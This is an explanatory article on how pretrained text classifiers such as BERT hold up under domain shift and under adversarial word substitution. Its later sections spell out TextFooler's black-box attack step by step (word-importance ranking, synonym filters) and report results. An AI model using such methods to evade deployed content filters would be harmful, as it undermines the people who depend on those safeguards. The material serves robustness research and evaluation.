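# Pretrained text classifiers: better accuracy on new domains, continued weakness to adversarial text

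## Pretrained text classifiers and two ways of testing them beyond their training data

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a short list, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative, toxic or harmless. Since the late 2010s, most researchers have built classifiers from pretrained transformers, neural networks that first learn to predict text on a large corpus and then learn one task from labelled examples. The usual test of a classifier is its in-domain accuracy, the share of correct labels on text from the same source as the training text. In use, the text may come from another genre or website, or from somebody who wants the classifier to fail. Pretrained transformers keep more of their accuracy than older models when the source of the text changes, but small, deliberate changes in wording still make them fail.

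Most of the experiments concern two tasks. In sentiment classification the model has to decide whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion; "Slow to start, but I would gladly watch it again" is positive. Natural language inference (NLI) concerns pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. Given the premise "A woman is playing a violin on a street corner", the hypothesis "Someone is making music" follows (entailment), "The street is empty" contradicts it, and "The woman is a student" is neutral, since the premise leaves the matter open. A handful of datasets recur:

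| Dataset | Task | Text |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment | Sentences from short movie reviews by critics |
| IMDb | Sentiment | Full-length movie reviews by ordinary viewers |
| Yelp | Sentiment | Restaurant reviews |
| SNLI | NLI | Sentence pairs that start from image captions |
| MNLI | NLI | Sentence pairs from ten genres, among them telephone calls, letters and fiction |
| GLUE | Several | A collection of language-understanding tasks that includes SST-2 and MNLI |

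### From word counts to fine-tuning

The simplest models in these comparisons are bag-of-words models. They count how often each word occurs and ignore word order, so "not bad, good" and "not good, bad" are the same input to them.

Later neural classifiers replaced the counts with word embeddings, vectors that represent one word each. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe compute these from large corpora, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Another network then turns the sequence of vectors into a label. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested three kinds in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*: a plain average of the vectors; a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the words in order and updates a running state; and a convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every short window of words. With fixed embeddings,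 the input vector for "bank" is the same beside "river" as beside "loan", and the network has to learn how words combine from the labelled examples alone.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced BERT, a model that does most of the learning in pretraining. It is a transformer, so each layer recomputes the vector at every position from the vectors at all positions, and the vector for "bank" comes to depend on the whole sentence. The researchers pretrained it on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia with two exercises that need no human labels. In the first, they picked 15% of the word pieces at random, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and trained the model to recover the originals from the context on both sides. In the other, they trained it to tell whether one passage had followed another in the corpus, which was true half the time.

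Fine-tuning then turns the network into a classifier. Every input begins with a special symbol, and the final layer produces a vector $C$ for that symbol. Fine-tuning adds one new weight matrix $W$, with a row for each label, and the label probabilities are $\mathrm{softmax}(CW^\top)$. For a two-label task, this adds 1,536 weights to the roughly 110 million pretrained parameters of the smaller version of BERT. Training on the labelled examples adjusts both the new weights and the pretrained parameters. For NLI, the premise and the hypothesis enter together with a separator between them, so the network can relate words across the two sentences from the first layer on. Three passes over the labelled data were enough for the GLUE tasks. On MNLI, the larger version of BERT reached 86.7%, compared with 76.4% for an LSTM given context-dependent word vectors from a separate pretrained model.

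Hendrycks and colleagues report that GloVe's vectors were trained on roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT on roughly 3 billion, so the amount of pretraining text does not explain the difference between BERT and the older models. But GloVe supplies only the input layer of a classifier, while BERT supplies every layer except the last.

Current large language models can also classify text without fine-tuning, using a few labelled examples in the prompt. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) treat the domain of those examples as equivalent to a fine-tuned model's training domain, so they can compare fine-tuned and prompted models on the same domain shifts.

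### The average over another domain

*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) defines both tests as training a model on texts from a distribution $D$ and measuring its accuracy on texts from a different distribution $D'$. Under a natural shift, $D'$ consists of text that people wrote without trying to fool the model, while in an adversarial test somebody constructs $D'$ by altering texts.

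For the natural case, let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ a text and $y$ its correct label, and let $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In-domain accuracy, cross-domain accuracy and the generalization gap are then

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{in}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}(f(x)=y)\big]$$

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{cross}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D'}\big[\mathbf{1}(f(x)=y)\big]$$

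$$\mathrm{gap} = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{in}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{cross}}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the distribution, in practice the share of a test set that the model labels correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues obtained a $D'$ either by pairing two similar datasets (training on SST-2 and testing on IMDb, and the reverse) or by splitting one dataset by its metadata, for example by sorting Yelp reviews into American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants.

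"More robust" can mean higher accuracy on other domains or a smaller gap between in-domain and cross-domain accuracy, and the two measures can rank models differently. Suppose one model scores 94% in-domain and 86% on another domain, while a weaker model scores 82% and 79%. The weaker model has the smaller gap, 3 points against 8, but is the worse choice on both domains. A high in-domain score also doesn't guarantee a small gap. Hendrycks and colleagues describe as flawed the explanation that pretrained transformers are robust simply because they are more accurate.

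The gap has a further weakness, which Calderon and colleagues bring out with a thought experiment. A model that trains on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on each of two other domains, B and C. The gap is 15 points both times. Now suppose that the same model would have scored 80 on B if it had trained on B, and 70 on C if it had trained on C. On B the change of domain costs 5 points, and the other 10 arise because B is harder than A. On C the model does 5 points *better* than it would have done with training data from C itself, and the whole gap comes from C's difficulty. Write $s(A,B)$ for the score of a model that trains on A and is then put to work on B. The decomposition is

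$$\underbrace{s(A,A)-s(A,B)}_{\text{source drop}} = \underbrace{s(B,B)-s(A,B)}_{\text{target drop}} + \underbrace{s(A,A)-s(B,B)}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}$$

"Source drop" is another name for the generalization gap. Calderon and colleagues studied more than 14,000 domain shifts and found that a large source drop often occurs because the new domain is harder. Most studies still report only the source drop, because measuring the target drop requires enough labelled text from the new domain to train a second model.

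### The worst case around each text

In an adversarial test, an attacker makes small changes to a text that the model labels correctly, looking for a version that people would still label the same way but the model gets wrong. Such a version is called an adversarial example. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports one case involving a convolutional network and a movie review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than". The network correctly labelled the review as negative, but labelled it positive when "found" was replaced with "discovered".

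Let $B(x)$ contain the text $x$ and every variant that the rules of the attack permit. Adversarial accuracy is the share of texts on which the model is right about *all* of them:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{x'\in B(x)} \mathbf{1}(f(x')=y)\Big]$$

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, express the same idea as accuracy on the perturbation near each input that raises the model's loss the most. The average is still over the original distribution $D$, but a text now counts as a failure if the model misclassifies even one of its variants.

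Even a short text has many variants. If it has $N$ words and each word has $M$ permitted substitutes, Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, count $(M+1)^N-1$ altered texts, because each position offers $M+1$ choices. With 20 words and 10 substitutes each, that is $11^{20}-1$, or about $6.7\times10^{20}$. If a classifier mislabels one in a million of these variants, its average accuracy over them is 99.9999%, and someone who tries a thousand at random has about one chance in a thousand of seeing any error. But an attacker who searches for errors needs to find only one of about $6.7\times10^{14}$. The error rate here is invented, so the example shows only that average and worst-case performance can differ, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do for a given classifier.

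Under the substitution lists of Jia and colleagues, the median IMDb review has $10^{31}$ variants and the largest number for any review is $10^{271}$, too many to check. Researchers instead run a word-substitution attack, a search that replaces words with near-synonyms until the prediction changes, and report the accuracy that remains. This is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a better search might find more errors. Jia and colleagues also computed a lower bound by tracking the range of values that any combination of substitutions could produce in each layer of the network. For a convolutional network trained with randomly altered reviews added to its data, the upper bound on IMDb was 35.2% and the lower bound was 0.3%, so the true value could lie anywhere between them. When they trained the network to keep an upper bound on its worst-case loss low, the two figures were 75.0%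 and 74.2%.

*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) points out that measured accuracy also rises when the attacker is allowed fewer queries to the model, and that the field had no established protocol for setting this limit at the time.

Many papers report the attack success rate instead:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{correct predictions that the attack changes to wrong ones}}{\text{correct predictions that it attacks}}$$

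*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) counts only correctly classified texts, because otherwise a model's ordinary accuracy would distort the measure of its robustness. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), however, divide by the size of the whole test set in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*. If a model labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly and an attack changes 720 of those 900 predictions, the attack success rate is 80% by the formula above and 72% with the survey's denominator. The model's accuracy under attack is 18%, which equals $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{in}}\times(1-\mathrm{ASR})$ when ASR has the first denominator and the attack covers every correct prediction. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* defines adversarial accuracy as 100 minus the attack success rate, which would give 20%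 or 28% here, depending on the denominator. Comparing numbers from different papers therefore requires checking how each paper defines them.

All of these measures assume that the altered text keeps its correct label. Wang and colleagues cite a study of existing perturbation methods in which a significant portion of the altered texts had changed labels or caused strong disagreement among human raters. In such cases, what is counted as a classifier error may be a flaw in the attack.

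### Fresh attacks and fixed test sets

Researchers run adversarial tests in two ways that measure different things. They can run the attack afresh against every model, or generate adversarial examples once and reuse them as a fixed test set. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020) calls these targeted and static evaluation, and reports that papers had caused confusion and even conflicting conclusions by not saying which one they used. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) makes the same distinction and tests its models both ways.

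To build a fixed set, researchers attack a model, called the surrogate, and then test other models on the resulting examples. If the set keeps only successful attacks on a single surrogate, that surrogate scores 0% by construction, and a different model may do much better just because it makes errors on different texts. An experiment by Yoo and Qi gives an idea of the size of this effect. They collected 1,000 altered texts that an ordinarily fine-tuned BERT had misclassified and gave them to a BERT with additional training on attacked texts. The second model labelled over 70% of them correctly on IMDb and Yelp. That is a real improvement on the old examples, but it doesn't show how many new ones a fresh search against the second model would find.

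Fixed test sets still have practical advantages. Every model is tested on the same texts, people can check the labels beforehand, and the result is an ordinary accuracy score. A fresh attack comes closer to the worst case in the formula, but it takes more computation, and the results depend on the choice of attack and its budget.

A classifier may improve on natural shifts without improving under attack, or improve under attack without improving on natural shifts. Wang and colleagues describe the connection between the two as relatively underexplored, and cite work on image classifiers in which robustness to synthetic changes brought little or no improvement under natural ones. For text, the first question is whether pretraining improves both cross-domain accuracy and accuracy under attack. The second is whether adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs perturbed to raise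 its loss, helps or harms its accuracy on text from other domains.

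## Tests on text from other domains

Hendrycks and colleagues compared thirteen models on seven datasets to find out whether pretraining improves cross-domain accuracy. They trained each model on one domain and then tested it on another without further training. The models were the bag-of-words model, the classifiers with word embeddings, BERT in two sizes, and three BERT variants: RoBERTa, which has more pretraining data; ALBERT, which has far fewer parameters; and DistilBERT, a smaller network trained to imitate BERT.

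| Dataset | Task | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb | Sentiment | Training on one and testing on the other, in both directions |
| Yelp | Sentiment | American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants |
| Amazon | Star rating from 1 to 5 | Five categories of clothing and shoes, plus music and movies |
| MNLI | NLI | Training on telephone calls, testing on letters and face-to-face talk |
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | Two sources of captions, two sources of news |
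| ReCoRD | Reading comprehension | CNN and Daily Mail articles |

The largest contrast appeared on STS-B, where a model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. A model's score is the correlation between its ratings and people's, multiplied by 100. After training on image captions, an LSTM with word2vec embeddings scored 75.7 on other image captions and 38.3 on video captions, while RoBERTa scored 94.2 and 94.3, respectively. The paper gives the LSTM's drop as "over 35%", which is a difference in points and amounts to about half of its score on image captions.

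This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of pretraining. The older models turned each sentence into a vector separately and measured the angle between the two vectors, whereas the transformers read both sentences together. None of the thirteen models was a transformer without pretraining, so these results can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the architecture. When RoBERTa was trained on the news headlines in STS-B, its score fell from 91.3 on headlines to 75.5 on MSRpar, another collection of news sentences.

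Sentiment classification is a fairer test because every model takes a single text as input. After training on IMDb, the GloVe LSTM, the GloVe convolutional network and the smaller BERT scored 91.3%, 91.0% and 91.8% on IMDb, so in-domain accuracy gave almost no reason to prefer BERT. On SST-2, however, BERT scored 87.6%, while the LSTM scored 79.9% and the convolutional network 80.0%.

When the models were trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb instead, the convolutional network's accuracy fell by 3.8 points and BERT's by 4.4, though BERT was still much more accurate on IMDb (87.5% against 81.0%). The convolutional network's drop was smaller because IMDb is the easier dataset for it. When trained and tested on the same dataset, it scores 91.0% on IMDb and only 84.8% on SST-2. Its 3.8-point drop therefore understates how much accuracy it loses from the change of domain.

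Because Hendrycks and colleagues ran these pairs in both directions, their scores allow a correction. The source drop from A to B contains the difference in difficulty $s(A,A)-s(B,B)$, and the source drop from B to A contains the same term with the opposite sign. In the average of the two, the term cancels:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(s(A,A)-s(A,B)\big)+\big(s(B,B)-s(B,A)\big)\Big]$$

Applying this to the published scores gives the following average losses in points. The same cancellation works for Yelp when the average covers all twelve ordered pairs of cuisines.

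| Domains | Bag of words | GloVe LSTM | GloVe conv. network | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb | 7.2 | 8.4 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| STS-B, captions | 38.4 | 36.7 | 29.8 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| STS-B, news | 36.7 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 11.5 | 17.3 | 9.4 |
| Yelp cuisines | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Pretrained transformers lose much less accuracy than the older models on the first three rows. On Yelp, the convolutional network loses as little as BERT or RoBERTa, presumably because reviews of Italian and Japanese restaurants, for example, are not very different. RoBERTa is still more accurate across the new cuisines, at about 92% against 89% for the convolutional network.

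The correction also changes the reading comprehension results. When models trained on CNN were tested on the Daily Mail, an older question-answering model lost 9.3 points and BERT Base lost 6.6. Both scores rose in the opposite direction, so the researchers suspected that the Daily Mail questions were harder. On average across both directions, the older model, BERT Base and BERT Large each lost about 1.5 points, and RoBERTa gained slightly.

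The MNLI and Amazon tests covered only transformers, so they don't show how transformers compare with older models. On MNLI, BERT Base trained on telephone conversations scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face talk. RoBERTa scored about eight points higher on all three, and its accuracy varied just as little. On Amazon reviews, BERT did well when it was trained on one category of clothing (men's, women's or baby) and tested on another, but much worse when it was trained on baby clothing and tested on music.

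### Model size, pretraining data and the possible explanations

BERT Large loses at least as many points as BERT Base in every row of the table above, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of ALBERT did not narrow the gap between domains either. They contrast this with image classification, where larger models do have smaller gaps. BERT Large was still about one point more accurate than BERT Base on the new domain in both sentiment experiments. Making a model smaller by distillation could increase the loss. DistilBERT lost 10.2 points going from CNN to the Daily Mail, while BERT Base lost 6.6.

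RoBERTa usually lost less accuracy than BERT Large, and the researchers attribute this to its larger and more varied pretraining data. That is plausible, but they call the data only one of the largest differences between the models. The amount and variety of the text also changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

The researchers offer three partial explanations for the advantage of pretrained transformers as a whole: the variety of the pretraining text, its amount, and learning from text without human labels. The size of GloVe's corpus counts against the second, though more text may still help a model that pretrains all its layers, as RoBERTa's results suggest. The third has a similar problem, because word2vec and GloVe also learn without human labels. However, they don't pretrain the part of the network that combines words into sentences. The experiments are consistent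 with this being the decisive difference, but a direct test would need to compare the same transformer with and without pretraining.

The study also tested whether classifiers become less confident on text unrelated to their task. The researchers gave SST-2 sentiment classifiers unrelated text, such as newsgroup posts and image captions, and set a confidence threshold that rejected 95% of it. At that threshold, the word2vec LSTM also rejected 92% of ordinary movie reviews, barely better than rejecting texts at random. The GloVe convolutional network rejected 63% of the reviews, RoBERTa 43% and BERT Base 33%. RoBERTa did worse than BERT here, so any benefit from its additional pretraining data did not extend to every kind of robustness.

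Hendrycks and colleagues excluded adversarial examples because they considered them "often disconnected from real-world performance concerns". In the same paragraph, they conclude that pretrained transformers are "overall far more robust than previous models". Their evidence supports that conclusion only for natural shifts. Later studies tested the same models on both natural shifts and adversarial text.

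### Wider and harder benchmarks

A pretrained model can lose less accuracy than an LSTM and still lose a lot. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy pretrained models keep over a wider range of tasks in *GLUE-X*. They fine-tuned 19 models on the training data of eight GLUE tasks and tested them on 15 datasets from other sources. For example, a model fine-tuned on SST-2 to classify sentiment was tested on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart, an Indian online shop.

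Every model lost accuracy, on average a fifth of its in-domain score. ELECTRA-large, the best of them, fell from 89.2 to 74.6. The researchers also recruited people with degrees in English, gave them instructions and a few in-domain examples, and had them label 1,000 items from each new dataset. They averaged 80.1, against a human score of 87.1 on the original tasks. (The human scores for three of the eight tasks were provisional when the paper appeared.)

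The averages conceal large differences between tasks:

| Task | ELECTRA-large, in-domain | ELECTRA-large, new datasets | People, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 97.3 | 94.7 | 92.4 |
| NLI (MNLI) | 89.3 | 76.9 | 84.1 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 74.3 | 37.9 | 59.0 |

On sentiment, ELECTRA-large outperforms the human annotators even outside its training domain. Almost half of the overall gap between the model and people comes from CoLA, which is scored by correlation rather than accuracy. CoLA's new test set comes from high-school English exams, with the wrong answers serving as unacceptable sentences. One of them is "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." This is arguably a mistake of sense rather than grammar, so a model that learned the original definition of the label could reasonably accept it. Another of the 15 datasets, HANS, consists of sentence pairs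 designed to catch models that rely on shallow cues in sentence structure. *GLUE-X* therefore mixes changes of domain with changes in what the label means and with deliberately difficult items, so its 20% figure overestimates the effect of a change of genre alone.

The benchmark also qualifies the finding on size. In all seven model families that Yang and colleagues tested in several sizes, the large version kept a greater share of its in-domain score than the base version. The differences were mostly one or two percentage points, and the researchers conclude that model type matters more than parameter count. For example, ALBERT-base, with 12 million parameters, averaged 65.3 on the new datasets, while DistilBERT, with 66 million, averaged 61.9.

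Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that the usual pairs of datasets are too similar to test robustness. They averaged the sentence vectors of each sentiment dataset and compared the averages. SST and IMDb, both collections of movie reviews, had a similarity of 84.6 out of 100, one of the highest values of any pair. They then fine-tuned T5-large, a transformer that writes out its answer as text, on Amazon reviews labeled positive, negative or neutral. It did about as well on IMDb (92.7%) and Yelp (89.3%) as on Amazon (90.9%). It scored lower on SST (75.2%), the SemEval dataset of tweets (49.9%) and DynaSent (47.4%), where random guessing among the three labels would score 33%.

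BOSS is a benchmark of large shifts between training and test text. It has five tasks, each with one training dataset and three test datasets. For each source of text, the selection favoured the dataset on which the fine-tuned model's performance fell most. The drops in natural language inference (NLI) are similar to those in sentiment analysis. A model that scored 89.4% on MNLI scored 63.3% on WANLI, a set of sentence pairs generated by a language model, and 37.1% on pairs about contracts.

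BOSS selects datasets by how much a model's accuracy drops from the source dataset, so its results describe hard cases by design. This rule also favours datasets that would be difficult for any model, whatever its training domain. DynaSent is partly adversarial, because its creators picked sentences that were difficult for existing models and asked people to write others that would fool them. Distance between topics does not explain its difficulty, since its average sentence vector has a similarity of 89.0 with that of Yelp, on which the same model does well.

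Yuan and colleagues also varied model size, training length, the amount of training data and the number of adjustable parameters to see how in-domain and cross-domain scores changed together. For sentiment, the cross-domain score rose linearly with the in-domain score but more slowly, so the gap widened as models improved. For NLI, the cross-domain score often fell at first and began to rise only once in-domain accuracy was high. The researchers suggest that models first learn shortcuts, such as counting the words that the two sentences share, and learn the actual task later. Accuracy fell throughout as in-domain accuracy rose on only one test set, a collection of online comments altered by adversarial attacks.

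### Wrong labels in the training data

*Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) reports that transformers were less robust than older models to noisy data, meaning wrong labels in the training set. Mishra and colleagues took ten of the models that Hendrycks and colleagues had used and flipped 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training labels in SST-2 and IMDb. They left the test texts unchanged, so the experiment involved no change of domain and does not contradict the results above, despite the paper's title. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023), a survey, does discuss annotation mistakes and differences between domains together, as forms of "systematic data variance".

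With 30% of the labels flipped, the accuracies changed as follows:

| Model | Clean labels | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of word2vec vectors | 80.8 | 80.5 |
| word2vec LSTM | 86.3 | 82.9 |
| GloVe convolutional network | 90.8 | 72.9 |
| BERT Base | 91.4 | 80.4 |
| BERT Large | 93.7 | 88.0 |
| RoBERTa | 94.9 | 88.7 |

The LSTM loses less accuracy than any of the transformers, and BERT Base ends up less accurate than the LSTM. But RoBERTa and BERT Large remain the most accurate models in the table. Mishra and colleagues rank the models by a different measure, roughly the percentage of flipped labels per point of accuracy lost. At the first step, with 30% of labels flipped, the summed word vectors lose 0.23 points and score about 130, while RoBERTa loses 6.2 points and scores about 5. A model with mediocre accuracy therefore scores very high if its accuracy hardly changes. The experiment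 is a good reason to check training labels before fine-tuning BERT Base, but it doesn't suggest that an LSTM would do better on a new domain.

### Large language models as classifiers

By 2026, the comparison between BERT and LSTMs is of only historical interest. Someone with unlabeled text from a new domain can, in practice, either reuse a classifier that others fine-tuned on different data or prompt a large language model. A model that works from instructions alone has no training domain in the earlier sense, so there is no generalization gap to measure, only its accuracy on the new text.

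Yuan and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 with gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, giving it instructions and no examples:

| Test set | Fine-tuned T5 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (T5's training domain) | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| SST | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| SemEval tweets | 49.9 | 68.3 |
| DynaSent | 47.4 | 74.5 |
| MNLI (T5's training domain) | 89.4 | 68.8 |
| WANLI | 63.3 | 49.0 |
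| ContractNLI | 37.1 | 50.8 |

The fine-tuned model scores higher on its own domains, but the prompted model scores higher on most others. However, the researchers chose these test sets partly because a fine-tuned T5 did badly on them. Almost any other model would look better on such texts, for the same reason that a surrogate scores worst on adversarial examples found against it. On *GLUE-X*, whose datasets were not chosen for being difficult for a particular model, gpt-3.5-turbo averaged 66.9 with one example per label, well below ELECTRA-large at 74.6. On sentiment alone, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 95.9 on the new datasets.

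Newer evidence more clearly favours prompting. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) sorted social-media posts in five languages into joy, sadness, anger and fear. They fine-tuned two multilingual encoders (BERT-like models that read text and output labels) on each of ten datasets in turn, then tested them on that dataset and on the others. They compared these encoders with five systems that were not trained on the data. The best three were GPT-6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, and two "decision models", which return a probability for each option on a list.

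The scores are macro-F1, an average over the four emotions that gives rare and common ones equal weight. The three leading systems scored about 1 point below an encoder fine-tuned on the target dataset and 8 to 15 points above an encoder fine-tuned on another one. These figures imply that, six years after the first claims of robustness, a change of dataset still lowers a fine-tuned encoder's score by roughly 9 to 16 points. Part of this loss must come from annotators' instructions, which differ between emotion datasets, and that part would remain even if the posts were alike.

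Piccolo and colleagues say their test sets can't rule out that the prompted systems average 4 to 5 points worse than in-domain fine-tuning. On single datasets, either approach won by up to 22 points. For one of the two encoders, they are not confident that the prompted systems' advantage would carry over to other datasets.

Pretraining alone, without instructions or labels, does not produce a usable classifier. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark of classification without task-specific training, includes plain encoders as a baseline. On IMDb, DeBERTa-v3-large, a later relative of BERT, scored 49%, no better than guessing. After training on natural language inference (NLI), the same model scored 90%, although it had seen no labelled reviews. The NLI-trained model classifies a review by predicting whether the text entails a sentence such as "This review is positive". On a task that sorts banking queries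 into dozens of categories, the NLI-trained model scored only 36%.

Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, combined fine-tuning with prompting by training language models on many classification tasks at once, each with its own prompt. Accuracy improved on unseen tasks in adjacent domains. But the models sometimes failed to follow the prompt when the texts came from a familiar domain and the classification was completely different from the training tasks. Mixing general instruction-following examples into the training data reduced this problem.

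### Overlap between pretraining text and the new domain

These tests all require a domain that is new to the model, but fine-tuning data is only a small part of the text a pretrained model is trained on. If the pretraining corpus contained the test reviews, or many reviews like them, a high score would not show that the model can handle unfamiliar text.

The objection is weak for the original comparison between BERT and GloVe. BERT's corpus of books and Wikipedia can't have held many restaurant reviews or telephone transcripts, and GloVe's much larger corpus was far more likely to include text similar to the test sets. If familiarity with the test domains were the explanation, the GloVe models should have had the advantage. Familiarity could more plausibly explain RoBERTa's lead over BERT. A larger and more varied corpus may help because it teaches a model to cope with new domains or because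 it leaves fewer domains that are new, and the scores would look the same in both cases.

How much an overlap between the pretraining corpus and a benchmark matters depends on what the model saw. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) distinguishes exposure to a benchmark's annotation guidelines, raw texts, and labels. If the corpus contains the test set's labels, the experiment is worthless. Exposure to raw text is a milder problem, and a likely one for IMDb, whose reviews come from a public website. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), which searched a large web corpus for GLUE's test inputs, considers unlabelled copies of *training* examples mostly harmless for classification. In text generation, however, a model can reproduce what it has memorized.

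Searching for exact copies of test items can't settle whether a benchmark has leaked into pretraining data. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched four pretraining corpora for 82 datasets and notes that exact matching misses texts with small changes. For sentiment benchmarks, matching can also produce false positives, since a review can appear on the web without the benchmark itself having leaked. In experiments on summarization and question answering with GPT-2 Large, *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) found that other text from the same domain often helped as much as the test data itself. This is a more serious problem for tests of cross-domain accuracy than errors in matching, because removing every copied test item from the corpus would still leave the model familiar with the domain.

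Outsiders usually can't inspect a current language model's pretraining corpus. Yang and colleagues ask readers to treat their own GPT-3.5 results with caution for this reason, and *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that its test sets were new to the models. Such assumptions have become harder to defend. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) detected XNLI, a multilingual NLI test set, in all seven models it examined, and found that newer models were more likely to have been trained on benchmark data. The emotion datasets of Piccolo and colleagues are also public, so familiarity may account for some of GPT-6 Luna's lead over the transferred encoders. This matters little for labeling social-media posts, where familiarity with the domain is useful, but it makes the results a less reliable guide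 to accuracy on company records or other text that was never online. Yuan and colleagues consider a shift in time the only distribution shift that can be confirmed for these models, which means testing them on text published after their pretraining data ends.

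## Word-substitution attacks

BERT clearly outperformed classifiers built on fixed word embeddings on text from new domains, but its lead was much smaller when an attacker replaced words with near-synonyms. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked both kinds of classifier with a program called TextFooler, and BERT's accuracy on IMDb reviews fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. However, when other researchers showed people the replacement words, people often disagreed that the meaning had stayed the same. Estimates of BERT's weakness therefore depend heavily on which replacements a study accepts.

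### How TextFooler works

TextFooler needs no access to the classifier's parameters or training data. It submits texts and reads off the predicted label and the confidence scores. One sentence that it attacked comes from MR, a dataset of single sentences from movie reviews:

> The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality.

The attack first ranks the words by importance. It deletes one word at a time and records how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. If $X$ is the text, $Y$ its correct label, $F_Y$ the confidence in that label and $X_{\setminus w}$ the text without the word $w$, the importance of $w$ is

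$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

When deleting a word changes the predicted label, that word's score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label. TextFooler skips function words such as "the" and "when" because replacing them would usually break the grammar.

Starting with the most important word, the program looks up the 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings built for finding synonyms. Ordinary embeddings often put "good" close to "bad". These "counter-fitted" embeddings pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A neighbour has to pass three filters:

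- Its vector must be similar enough to that of the original word. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The minimum is 0.7 in the paper and 0.5 in two later descriptions of the attack.
- It must be the same part of speech as the original word.
- The sentence as a whole must stay similar. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate neural network, turns the old and new sentences into vectors, and the program compares those in the same way.

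If any remaining candidate changes the predicted label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it inserts the candidate that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the original label and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

In the example, "contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances" and "totally" became "fully". These three changes to a twelve-word sentence flipped an LSTM's label. A reader would still call the review negative, since the characters are still estranged from reality. But "engineered" is much less critical than "contrived", so the attack also removed some of the evidence for the correct label.

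Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues picked the words at random, while changing the same share of them and still searching for damaging replacements, BERT's accuracy on MR was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking.

### BERT and older models under the same attack

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset. In the two NLI datasets, they altered only the hypothesis. AG News consists of short news items that a model sorts into four topics, and ESIM is an NLI model built from LSTMs.

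| Dataset | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Convolutional network | 89.2 | 0.0 | 3.5% | 524 |
| IMDb | LSTM | 89.8 | 0.3 | 5.1% | 666 |
| IMDb | BERT | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| MR | Convolutional network | 78.0 | 2.8 | 14.3% | 123 |
| MR | LSTM | 80.7 | 3.1 | 14.9% | 126 |
| MR | BERT | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7% | 166 |
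| AG News | Convolutional network | 91.5 | 1.5 | 15.2% | 228 |
| AG News | LSTM | 91.3 | 3.8 | 18.6% | 273 |
| AG News | BERT | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0% | 357 |
| SNLI | ESIM | 86.5 | 5.1 | 18.1% | 58 |
| SNLI | BERT | 89.4 | 4.0 | 18.5% | 60 |
| MNLI | ESIM | 77.6 | 7.7 | 14.5% | 72 |
| MNLI | BERT | 85.1 | 9.6 | 15.2% | 78 |

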